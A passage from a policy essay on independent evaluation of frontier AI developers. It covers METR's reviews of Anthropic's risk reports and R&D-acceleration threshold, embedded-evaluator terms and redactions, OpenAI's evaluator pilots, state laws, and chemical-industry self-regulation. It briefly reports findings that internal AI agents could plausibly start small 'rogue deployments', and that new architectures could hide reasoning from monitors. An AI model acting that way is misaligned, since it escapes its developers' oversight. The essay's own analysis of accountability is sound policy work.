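METR accepted the low-risk conclusion because of evidence that appeared after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it automating any of them. Anthropic then prepared changes to the report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers those changes and notes that the report relies heavily on evidence the public cannot see, including the staff survey and Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR advised readers to rely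 on its original review, which covered the version Anthropic first submitted.

Poor evidence for a correct conclusion matters more when a company wants others to follow its example. Competitors can copy Anthropic's method, even though its conclusion applies only to its own models. Suppose that staff surveys give a reassuring result 90% of the time when a model is safe and 60% of the time when it is dangerous. A reassuring result should then raise someone's confidence that the model is safe from 90% to only about 93%. A competitor with a dangerous model could run the same survey, would probably get the same reassurance, and could truthfully say that it had followed Anthropic's practice.

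Anthropic can fairly answer that it was among the first to write such reports, and that early attempts at a difficult kind of argument will have faults. It also gave METR the material needed to find those faults. If competitors copied that openness along with the reports, Anthropic's example would still do some good. But they could just as easily publish similar reports without inviting anyone to review them.

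### The August risk report

Anthropic published its next *Risk Report* (2026) in August. The public version was 186 pages long, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which drew only on that version. Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It also revised its view of some chemical and biological risks after discovering a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. It kept its estimate for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because models now scored too high on its best tests for the tests to measure further improvement.

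METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's Risk Report with different levels of access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of the report and describes itself as relatively lightweight. For the section on automated research, METR staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data.

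Between the report and these reviews, METR also published a summary of its independent pre-release tests of Claude Opus 5.5. Such tests measure what a model can do, so they can't show whether the company followed its own policy.

### The threshold dispute

METR's main disagreement with the August report is about a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which METR calls an early-warning threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, paraphrases the July wording as two conditions:

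- Anthropic observes or expects its overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

The first condition covers expected as well as observed progress, so Anthropic can cross the threshold before its measurements show a doubling. The second requires only a plausible explanation. Both make sense for a warning that is meant to come before the danger.

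Anthropic acknowledged in its public August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the effect at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

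METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR also found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

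These findings are compatible, because an early warning should come while the risk is still low. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, so calling it false would be unfair, but it left out the uncertainty. No measurement of research speed is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and a reader of the private report would have known that Anthropic might be over the threshold. The company had an interest in being just below the threshold, because crossing it can trigger an outside review or a delay.

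### How fast was Anthropic improving its models?

On the same day, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a wider study of how much AI was speeding up the company's work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined data on test scores, training computation, headcount and the use of AI. According to the extracts on thezvi, Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases because it considered the information too sensitive.

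The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score so that researchers can compare models over time. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval accounts for uncertainty in fitting the trend, but not for METR's other choices of method. When METR varied those choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall judgement, which also drew on evidence that Anthropic later redacted, was that the acceleration was around two, though it said it would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. Brinsa noted that most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project held this view.

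The published estimates differ partly because they count different models.

| Estimate of the acceleration | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Less than 2 | Anthropic's public risk report, August 2026 |
| 1.97 | METR's calculation from one indicator in the private August report |
| At least 1.5 | Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 |
| 1.7 | Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 |
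| 1.9 | METR's estimate, including newer unreleased models |
| 1.4 | METR's estimate when it included models from all developers |

The figure from the September system card, which Mowshowitz gave on thezvi, is a minimum, so it does not contradict METR's. But someone who read only the card would probably have thought Anthropic was further from the threshold than it was. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said its estimate was higher than the Haiku card's because it included new, unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that Anthropic had finished training three such models between July and October.

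### Doubts about the doubling

In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez considered the philosopher Toby Ord's alternative reading of the scores the strongest objection to METR's finding. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Ord pointed out that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, and that larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. With that jump accounted for, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

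As an invented example, suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and then rose by 19. If a single jump accounted for 5 of the 19, the underlying rate would be 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old one. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, but that doesn't fully answer Ord. Computation can grow at a steady average rate and still increase in large steps, one of which might have fallen within the year METR measured.

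Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores were just the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic had left unredacted, not the main reason for METR's conclusion. METR did say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This may be a good answer, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can judge it.

METR gave two possible explanations for the lower estimate for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. If the earlier scores understated Anthropic's past rate of progress, some of the apparent acceleration isn't real. This affects the threshold, which compares current progress with the fastest earlier rate. If the true earlier rate was a fifth higher than METR measured, the factor of 1.9 falls to about 1.6.

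The index also favours tasks with clear right answers. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI is much less capable in messy, real work than benchmarks suggest. He used little or no Anthropic data because the company had not published comparable detail. His argument makes it riskier to infer from METR's main estimate that Anthropic's models are becoming useful, or dangerous, twice as fast. It doesn't refute the estimate itself, because METR limited it to "well-specified tasks". METR also said its figure might be too low, partly because some growth rates had recently risen further and the index had sometimes understated the models' effects in the real world.

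### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called the figure very uncertain. It thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted human researchers and was not yet making the most important contributions by itself, though they saw signs that this might soon change.

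Whether Anthropic had met both conditions of its threshold depends partly on how one reads the 80%. Suppose the pace of progress rose from 1 to 1.9. If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, the pace without it would have been about 1.2, so AI alone multiplied the pace by about 1.6. On a strict reading, AI has to cause the whole doubling, and Anthropic would still be some way short. On a looser reading, overall progress has to double and AI has to be a plausible main cause, which puts Anthropic very near the threshold or over it. Cotra thought the company had probably crossed it.

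The staff's own estimates were far higher. In informal Slack polls, those using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about twelve times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered this very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree.

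Cotra showed how such a large gain for individuals could fit with only a doubling of overall progress. AI progress comes from more training computation and better methods. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double total progress. But finding better methods takes experiments as well as people. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of improvement rises with the square root of researchers' working speed. Cotra widened the range to two to three times to allow for uncertainty, which would require researchers to work four to nine times as fast. She raised this to about ten because each improvement is harder to find than the last.

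The result is close to the staff's estimate, which shows that the polls are not absurd, but it depends on rough assumptions and doesn't make the polls reliable. If Anthropic published its survey questions and the full distribution of answers, outsiders could at least check for the faults that METR found in May.

METR saw no convincing sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new methods would stop progress in the next twelve months. It was not confident in this conclusion, because its view had changed several times as it received more information. An outside reviewer with less time or access might have settled on one of the earlier views.

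### Anthropic's reply

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied on X on the day METR published. In the post, which ETV Bharat reprinted, he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, although it was hard to say exactly how much. He defended the redactions and said METR had been completely free to form its own conclusions. He argued that reviewers with more access get a clearer picture and are better able to point out situations like this one.

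McCandlish did not respond to METR's finding that the public August report had understated the acceleration. He and Amodei normally approve risk reports, so he shared responsibility for the one METR criticized. He also left open whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. He promised that in the coming weeks the company would publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing, where it stood against the Responsible Scaling Policy, and what new safety and security measures it was taking.

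Earlier that week, according to Cotra, Anthropic had told investors in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez reported that in a later filing Anthropic said it had crossed the threshold, based on both its current pace and what it expected from its next models. It said it was evaluating the implications but did not say what it would do in response.

This supports METR's view that the threshold was close, but it doesn't prove that the August statement was wrong. Anthropic finished training at least two more models after the date the August report covered, and may have crossed the threshold with those. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, so the company had a strong reason to be candid there regardless of what METR had written.

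### What could outsiders have found without access?

Careful readers of public documents could have made some of METR's criticisms. Others required evidence that only Anthropic had.

| Finding | Could public documents alone have yielded it? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic overlooked faster research short of full automation | Yes, by examining the published argument |
| The staff survey was weak evidence | Largely |
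| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a negative one | Probably not, without the individual answers |
| Anthropic's internal monitoring had vulnerabilities | No |
| Anthropic privately thought it might exceed the factor of 2 | No |
| Progress had roughly doubled | In part |
| AI caused most of the acceleration | No |

Critics without inside access had already doubted Anthropic's staff surveys. In a LessWrong discussion under a post by wunan, people who had read only a system card suspected that the reported gains were inflated, and one cited METR's earlier finding that people overestimate how much AI helps them. Mowshowitz complained in his *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic conceded versions of his objections in the August report but left its conclusions unchanged. Such critics can check Anthropic's reasoning, but they have to accept the figures it gives them.

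The doubling is a mixed case. Mowshowitz observed that the scores of public models alone could also be explained by a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The unreleased models made that explanation much harder to defend. Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed outsider who studies AI risk, had predicted that research would speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result when he tested it against public data, but the test convinced him. He ran it after METR published, so he already knew what to look for.

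METR's explanation for the doubling is much harder to check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledged that much of what it saw had more than one plausible interpretation. Readers who doubt that AI caused most of the acceleration can't examine the evidence themselves, so they have to trust METR's judgement.

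## Can the checks be independent if the company chooses the checkers?

How far readers should trust METR's judgement depends on whether it was free to reach and publish conclusions that Anthropic disliked. Five questions test the independence of any outside reviewer:

- Who selects the reviewer?
- Who pays for the work?
- What may the reviewer see?
- What may the reviewer publish?
- What happens when the reviewer objects?

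A reviewer needs good answers to several of these questions at once. If a reviewer sees everything but needs permission to publish, the review is useful to the company but the public learns little from it. A reviewer who sees only selected documents is in little better position than a journalist, even with freedom to publish anything.

In the exposure model, q was the chance that outsiders expose a lapse. An inside reviewer can expose a lapse only if it notices the lapse and is able to publish it. If it notices 80% of lapses but can publish only 30% of those, q is 0.24. In the earlier example, a selfish company would keep a promise that cost it 3 only if q was at least 0.2, and one that cost it 6 only if q was at least 0.4. With this reviewer, the company would therefore keep only the first promise. If the reviewer could publish 60% of the lapses it noticed, q would be 0.48, and the company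 would keep both.

### The arrangement of 15 October

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". CNA reported that six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague who works on alignment.

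This is a good answer to what the reviewer may see, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (a model's internal design). Anthropic fears leaks of its architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Anthropic therefore decides when a secret matters enough to safety to share.

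The arrangement is weakest on selection, because Anthropic chose METR. Selection matters even when every candidate is honest, since honest evaluators can disagree about difficult evidence. Suppose five honest evaluators each independently have a 30% chance of accepting a doubtful safety argument. A company that picks one at random will have its argument accepted 30% of the time, but a company that can learn all five's views before hiring will find at least one who accepts it 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵).

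Nothing suggests that Anthropic chose METR for leniency, and METR had already called the evidence in one of Anthropic's risk reports inadequate. But Anthropic can choose a different reviewer next time. The Responsible Scaling Policy partly addresses this by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust approval over the reviewers of risk reports, although the Trust is part of Anthropic's governance.

Anthropic's stated standard is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Bot Mutiny reported that METR took no payment for its November study of Anthropic's progress but accepted free tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models. METR used them mostly to analyse data. The tokens were a small benefit compared with a fee. Operational dependence is harder to avoid, because an organisation that exists to examine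 frontier models needs developers to give it access, even if they never pay it.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank examiner works for a public authority, and the bank cannot end the examination by declining to renew a contract.

### The negotiations over publication

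In September, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". A Reuters report carried by The Indian Express cited two people familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One of the sources said the measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from being embedded at two companies at once.

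One source said that Anthropic's position in some of these talks appeared to have changed by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that "significant control" did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions and decided what to publish. Anthropic reserved the right to approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models operate. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports, and said that it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose major redactions.

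The terms Anthropic announced a week later fit its answer. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions within narrowly defined categories, but METR may dispute them publicly without revealing the redacted material.

Newer evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. METR is in the top tier, which combines similar publication rights with employee-like access. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, started in the lowest tier, where it is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report.

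A trial period can be justified, since an inexperienced reviewer can misread evidence or leak something dangerous. But Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. This gives SecureBio a reason to stay on good terms with the company it is judging, while Anthropic can stop it from publishing.

### What Anthropic removed in November

METR's study of how fast Anthropic was progressing ran under older terms. Anthropic co-founder McCandlish, who responded to the study, said the work began well before the embedded-evaluator programme and was separate from it. The redactions therefore can't show whether Anthropic is keeping its October promises, but they show how much a company may want to remove when it has the right to.

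METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on thezvi. Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR could disclose only what access it had, whether Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on them. In the published version, METR wrote that it had shared its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

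Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. In the post that ETV Bharat reprinted, McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup would give away commercially sensitive information and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger METR was warning about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though the company was still weighing it.

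This is a better argument for redaction than ordinary commercial secrecy. If the evidence explains how to accelerate AI research, everyone has a reason to keep it from spreading to every competitor. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and readers can't tell which purpose a given redaction served. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supported the idea. Legislators could then read the full report without giving the evidence to competitors.

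Cotra (2026) had made the case for openness six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writing for herself and not for METR. She argued that companies learn about one another's safety work mainly from public documents, because private exchanges between competitors are legally and socially awkward. Published evidence also brings in scientists who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than company employees do from moving fast, and it lets outsiders judge the reviewers. If a reviewer publishes only a verdict, nobody can easily tell whether the investigation was any good, and a company can more easily get away with hiring a friendly reviewer.

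Cotra's last point is that each redaction makes the choice of reviewer more important, because it is harder for other scientists to catch a lenient reviewer when they can't see all the evidence.

The October terms should improve on this, but perhaps not by much. The categories of redaction are narrow and agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly that Anthropic has redacted too much. But Anthropic's October announcement lists computing and training information as examples of what it considers commercially sensitive, and evidence about the causes of faster progress could easily count as either.

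Anthropic has not always used the powers it had. It could have vetoed the October review of its misalignment assessment, but it let the review be published without redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues reported that they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's check before publication. METR also published its view that Anthropic might have crossed its own threshold, when Anthropic could have redacted the non-public figures behind that view. These cases count in favour of both organisations, but we can't tell from them what a reviewer decided not to write.

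### What METR held back

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and information about how it used and monitored them. METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them very hard to stop.

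The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements that required it to submit certain reports for approval. But any of the companies could have left the project silently before approving the use of its non-public information. They could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR explicitly mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

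Letting companies withdraw silently can make a whole industry look safer than it is. Suppose a reviewer examines ten companies and finds serious problems at three, and two of those three withdraw. The published report then covers eight companies and shows serious problems at one, a rate of about 13% when the true rate is 30%. The report on METR's pilot names all four participants, but readers can't tell whether a fifth began and left.

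METR also wrote that its work depends on strong relationships with the companies, and that this affected its judgement about which redactions to resist. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

Leaving out a weak and marginal criticism is normal editing, and METR stood by its conclusions. But METR admitted that relationships partly influenced its choices, and readers cannot check how weak the omitted claims were. METR and Redwood Research similarly said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted their report on the Hugging Face attack. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators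 know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

The missing comparisons matter more to Anthropic's strategy than the missing criticisms do, because a race to the top needs an audience that can tell who is ahead. If METR reports that agents at four companies might start small rogue deployments, the finding embarrasses all four. It doesn't help a recruit choose between their offers, the company with the best monitoring gains nothing from it, and competitors that lag behind feel no particular pressure to improve. Akerlof described the same pooled reputation in markets where buyers can't distinguish one seller from another.

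METR had a reasonable excuse for not ranking the four companies, since they are rivals and might never have joined a pilot that did. The joint report also gave the public a fuller account of a danger than any of them had given alone. A later version could keep this advantage and still publish a few standard measurements for each company, such as the share of dangerous actions its monitoring catches. An industry-wide rule would help because companies could no longer avoid the comparison by declining to take part.

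Embedding evaluators in companies won't automatically produce comparisons between developers either. METR's team at Anthropic works behind an internal information barrier, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's findings. The barrier protects trade secrets, but it also makes it harder for anyone at METR to notice that one developer's safeguards are weaker than another's.

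### OpenAI's version of the pledge

OpenAI's November agreements were a weaker version of Anthropic's top tier, even though Altman had pledged to match it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that many assessors need OpenAI's approval for every researcher they send, and that OpenAI can decide which employees they interview. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the article's criticism.

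Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI examining whether models try to undermine the mechanisms that keep them or their successors under control. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons. It can also ask that confidential information be redacted, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for this merely because a finding is unfavourable.

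Under an unusual rule, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. NPR added that the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them without being pre-approved. An employee who wants to report a problem quietly therefore has little reason to approach them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

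Three other organisations have different tasks and terms:

- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It sets its own priorities within the agreed access, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed.
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. According to Mowshowitz, Transluce can't tell the public its results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
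- Goodfire will study the insides of models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so its work looks more like technical help than an audit.

None of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which Mowshowitz considers the main purpose of an embedded evaluator. He still welcomed the agreements, because the partners were credible and nobody had forced OpenAI to sign. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships. It said assessors could ask to speak to other employees.

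The publication terms of the main reviews differ considerably.

| Review | What the company could block or remove | What the reviewer could say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's four-company report | Non-public information about itself | Whether redactions mattered greatly to the conclusions |
| METR on misalignment at Anthropic, October | Any part of the review, or all of it | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything |
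| METR on acceleration at Anthropic, November | Any non-public information | Whether findings depended on the redactions |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Information in narrow, agreed categories | Which redactions it considers excessive |
| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not findings merely for being unfavourable | How redactions and refusals affect its conclusions |

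On paper, the newer contracts give reviewers more freedom. Readers will learn more about their worth when a reviewer finds something truly damaging.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An inside reviewer also depends on employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been on the team that worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported OpenAI's explanation that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

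Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that on 1 September a news site claimed OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI looked for a leak. Balesni said the company's investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, a contractor METR had hired for the Hugging Face investigation, as the suspected source. The investigators asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him and found that some had used disappearing messages. A company spokeswoman said Signal was not an approved channel, but that its use was not the only reason for the firings.

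All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to the news site. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had shared a proposal to keep models' reasoning readable, but he said he had removed company secrets and that OpenAI had authorised him to speak with Greenblatt. Wang said OpenAI fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove that access, had opened a sensitive message by mistake and had reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

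Outsiders can't decide between these accounts. OpenAI has not said which information the researchers mishandled, and the researchers say they never received a written explanation. A company is entitled to dismiss people who leak its secrets. But even if OpenAI was right, the episode can discourage its staff from cooperating with reviewers, because they don't know what they are allowed to share. Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties, and he asked companies to write clear rules on how employees may deal with auditors.

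The dispute centres on details of model architecture, which Anthropic also keeps secret from METR. The three researchers had warned OpenAI that new architectures could make AI more capable and harder to monitor. Today's models write out much of their reasoning, which investigators used to understand the Hugging Face attack, but a new architecture could remove that evidence. Companies therefore have a strong commercial reason to hide their designs, even though reviewers have an equally strong safety reason to see them.

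### What laws require

Reviewers who work under contract have access only as long as both sides want the contract to continue. A law could give them access that a company can't withdraw, but the main American rules so far rely mostly on developers' own disclosures.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state's attorney general can seek fines for violations. The law protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they report a serious danger. The law does not require an outside audit. A developer must disclose how much it used outside evaluators, but it can comply by saying it used none.

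New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, similarly requires companies to publish frameworks and report incidents to the state. Under both laws, the company neither selects nor pays the official who receives the reports, so the official is more independent in that respect than a checker under any of the contracts. But the official relies largely on what the company chooses to send.

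In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the signatories agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators, which could let outsiders examine the evidence directly. Trump has called the one-page agreement "morally binding", but it is voluntary and contains no rules for how evaluators should do their work. The companies still select the evaluators and negotiate their terms. The accord doesn't guarantee any of the minimum conditions set out in a letter signed by more than 200 researchers, which include independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

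Lawsuits are another source of outside scrutiny. In November, California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro, the attorney general claimed that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A lawsuit normally allows the state to demand documents and question witnesses under oath. OpenAI can contest those demands, but it can't choose the lawyers who make them. However, this kind of scrutiny usually comes after something has gone wrong.

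### Rules that companies write for themselves

SB 53 lets each developer write the framework that the state will hold it to. In February 2026, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as reaching the "High" level for hacking abilities in its Preparedness Framework. The group read the framework as requiring safeguards at that level against the model acting contrary to OpenAI's intentions, and said OpenAI had released the model without them.

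OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant those safeguards for models that combined strong hacking abilities with the ability to work autonomously for long periods, and it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had shown that autonomy. It said it was confident it had complied with the law.

The complaint shows a strength of SB 53, because an outside group with no special access could compare a published promise with a published account of a release, and had a legal basis for complaining. It also shows a weakness, because the company wrote the rule, tested the model, and then explained what the rule meant. To overrule the company, the state would have to prove that it had misread its own words.

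Fines for breaking a framework also encourage developers to write vague ones. A violation is easy to prove if the developer promised to run a named test every three months, but almost never provable if it promised only "appropriate" testing. The maximum fine of $1 million is small for a company that investors valued at $380 billion in February. The embarrassment of a public violation probably matters more, but it also falls mainly on companies that made clear promises.

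In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's requirements and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary standard. This is a sensible way to adopt ambitious goals without making each one a legal liability. But it also means that a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't automatically breach the framework that California enforces. Whether Anthropic's "safety framework" has the force of law therefore depends on which document is meant.

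A law could avoid much of this problem by setting the minimum standard and taking the choice of evaluator away from the company. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal to Congress, which includes a system for assigning evaluators, would partly do this. Regulators in the Indian state of Gujarat tried something similar with pollution auditors. If such a system worked, the selection and payment of evaluators would be more independent of the company than under Anthropic's arrangement with METR.

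The wording would matter, and so would who wrote it. The leaked draft bill that Calvin complained about in October extends the selection problem from checkers to rules, because a developer that drafts legislation helps choose how it will be inspected. Developers know better than most legislators what evidence an inspector would need, so legislators should consult them, but they should also get independent advice before accepting a developer's draft.

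### A promised delay and a prospectus

Amodei announced on 30 November, alongside his proposals for a law, that Anthropic would delay training by at least six weeks. Outsiders have only Anthropic's word for this. To confirm the delay, they would need the original schedule as well as the date on which training finally begins, because a company could call a January start a postponement even if it had always planned to start then. They would also need to know how much preparatory training continued in the meantime.

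METR's embedded team could be well placed to check, because employees can see schedules and records of computing use. Anthropic could make the promise verifiable by asking METR to publish the planned date and the actual one. Competitors could not learn how to build anything from either date.

Anthropic does not control the legal check on statements in its share-offering prospectus. Under American securities law, investors can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in it, and the company can be liable even if the mistake was honest. The directors and the banks selling the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, so they have a reason to question what the company tells them.

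Securities law, however, protects people who buy shares. It requires Anthropic to be truthful about what a reasonable investor would consider important, including risks that could ruin the business. A company can meet that duty by warning that its models may cause great harm, and then keep building them. People who own no shares have no claim under the prospectus if the models harm them.

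## What happened in other industries that regulated themselves?

Decades ago, chemical makers and nuclear power companies promised more safety than the law demanded, as AI developers do now, and researchers have studied the results. Some of these programmes achieved a great deal and others almost nothing, depending largely on who checked the companies and what happened to those that failed.

### Responsible Care without outside checks

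In 1984, a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that favourable opinion of the industry in the United States fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In October 1989, the industry's main trade association created a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to take part.

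The programme's codes contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could do so by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

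King and Lenox could test the results because American law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals. They studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size in the same line of business.

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. In one of the study's models, non-members' yearly reductions in emissions were about 11 percentage points larger after 1990 than before, while members' were only about 2 points larger. The whole industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions even if it was improving more slowly than non-members.

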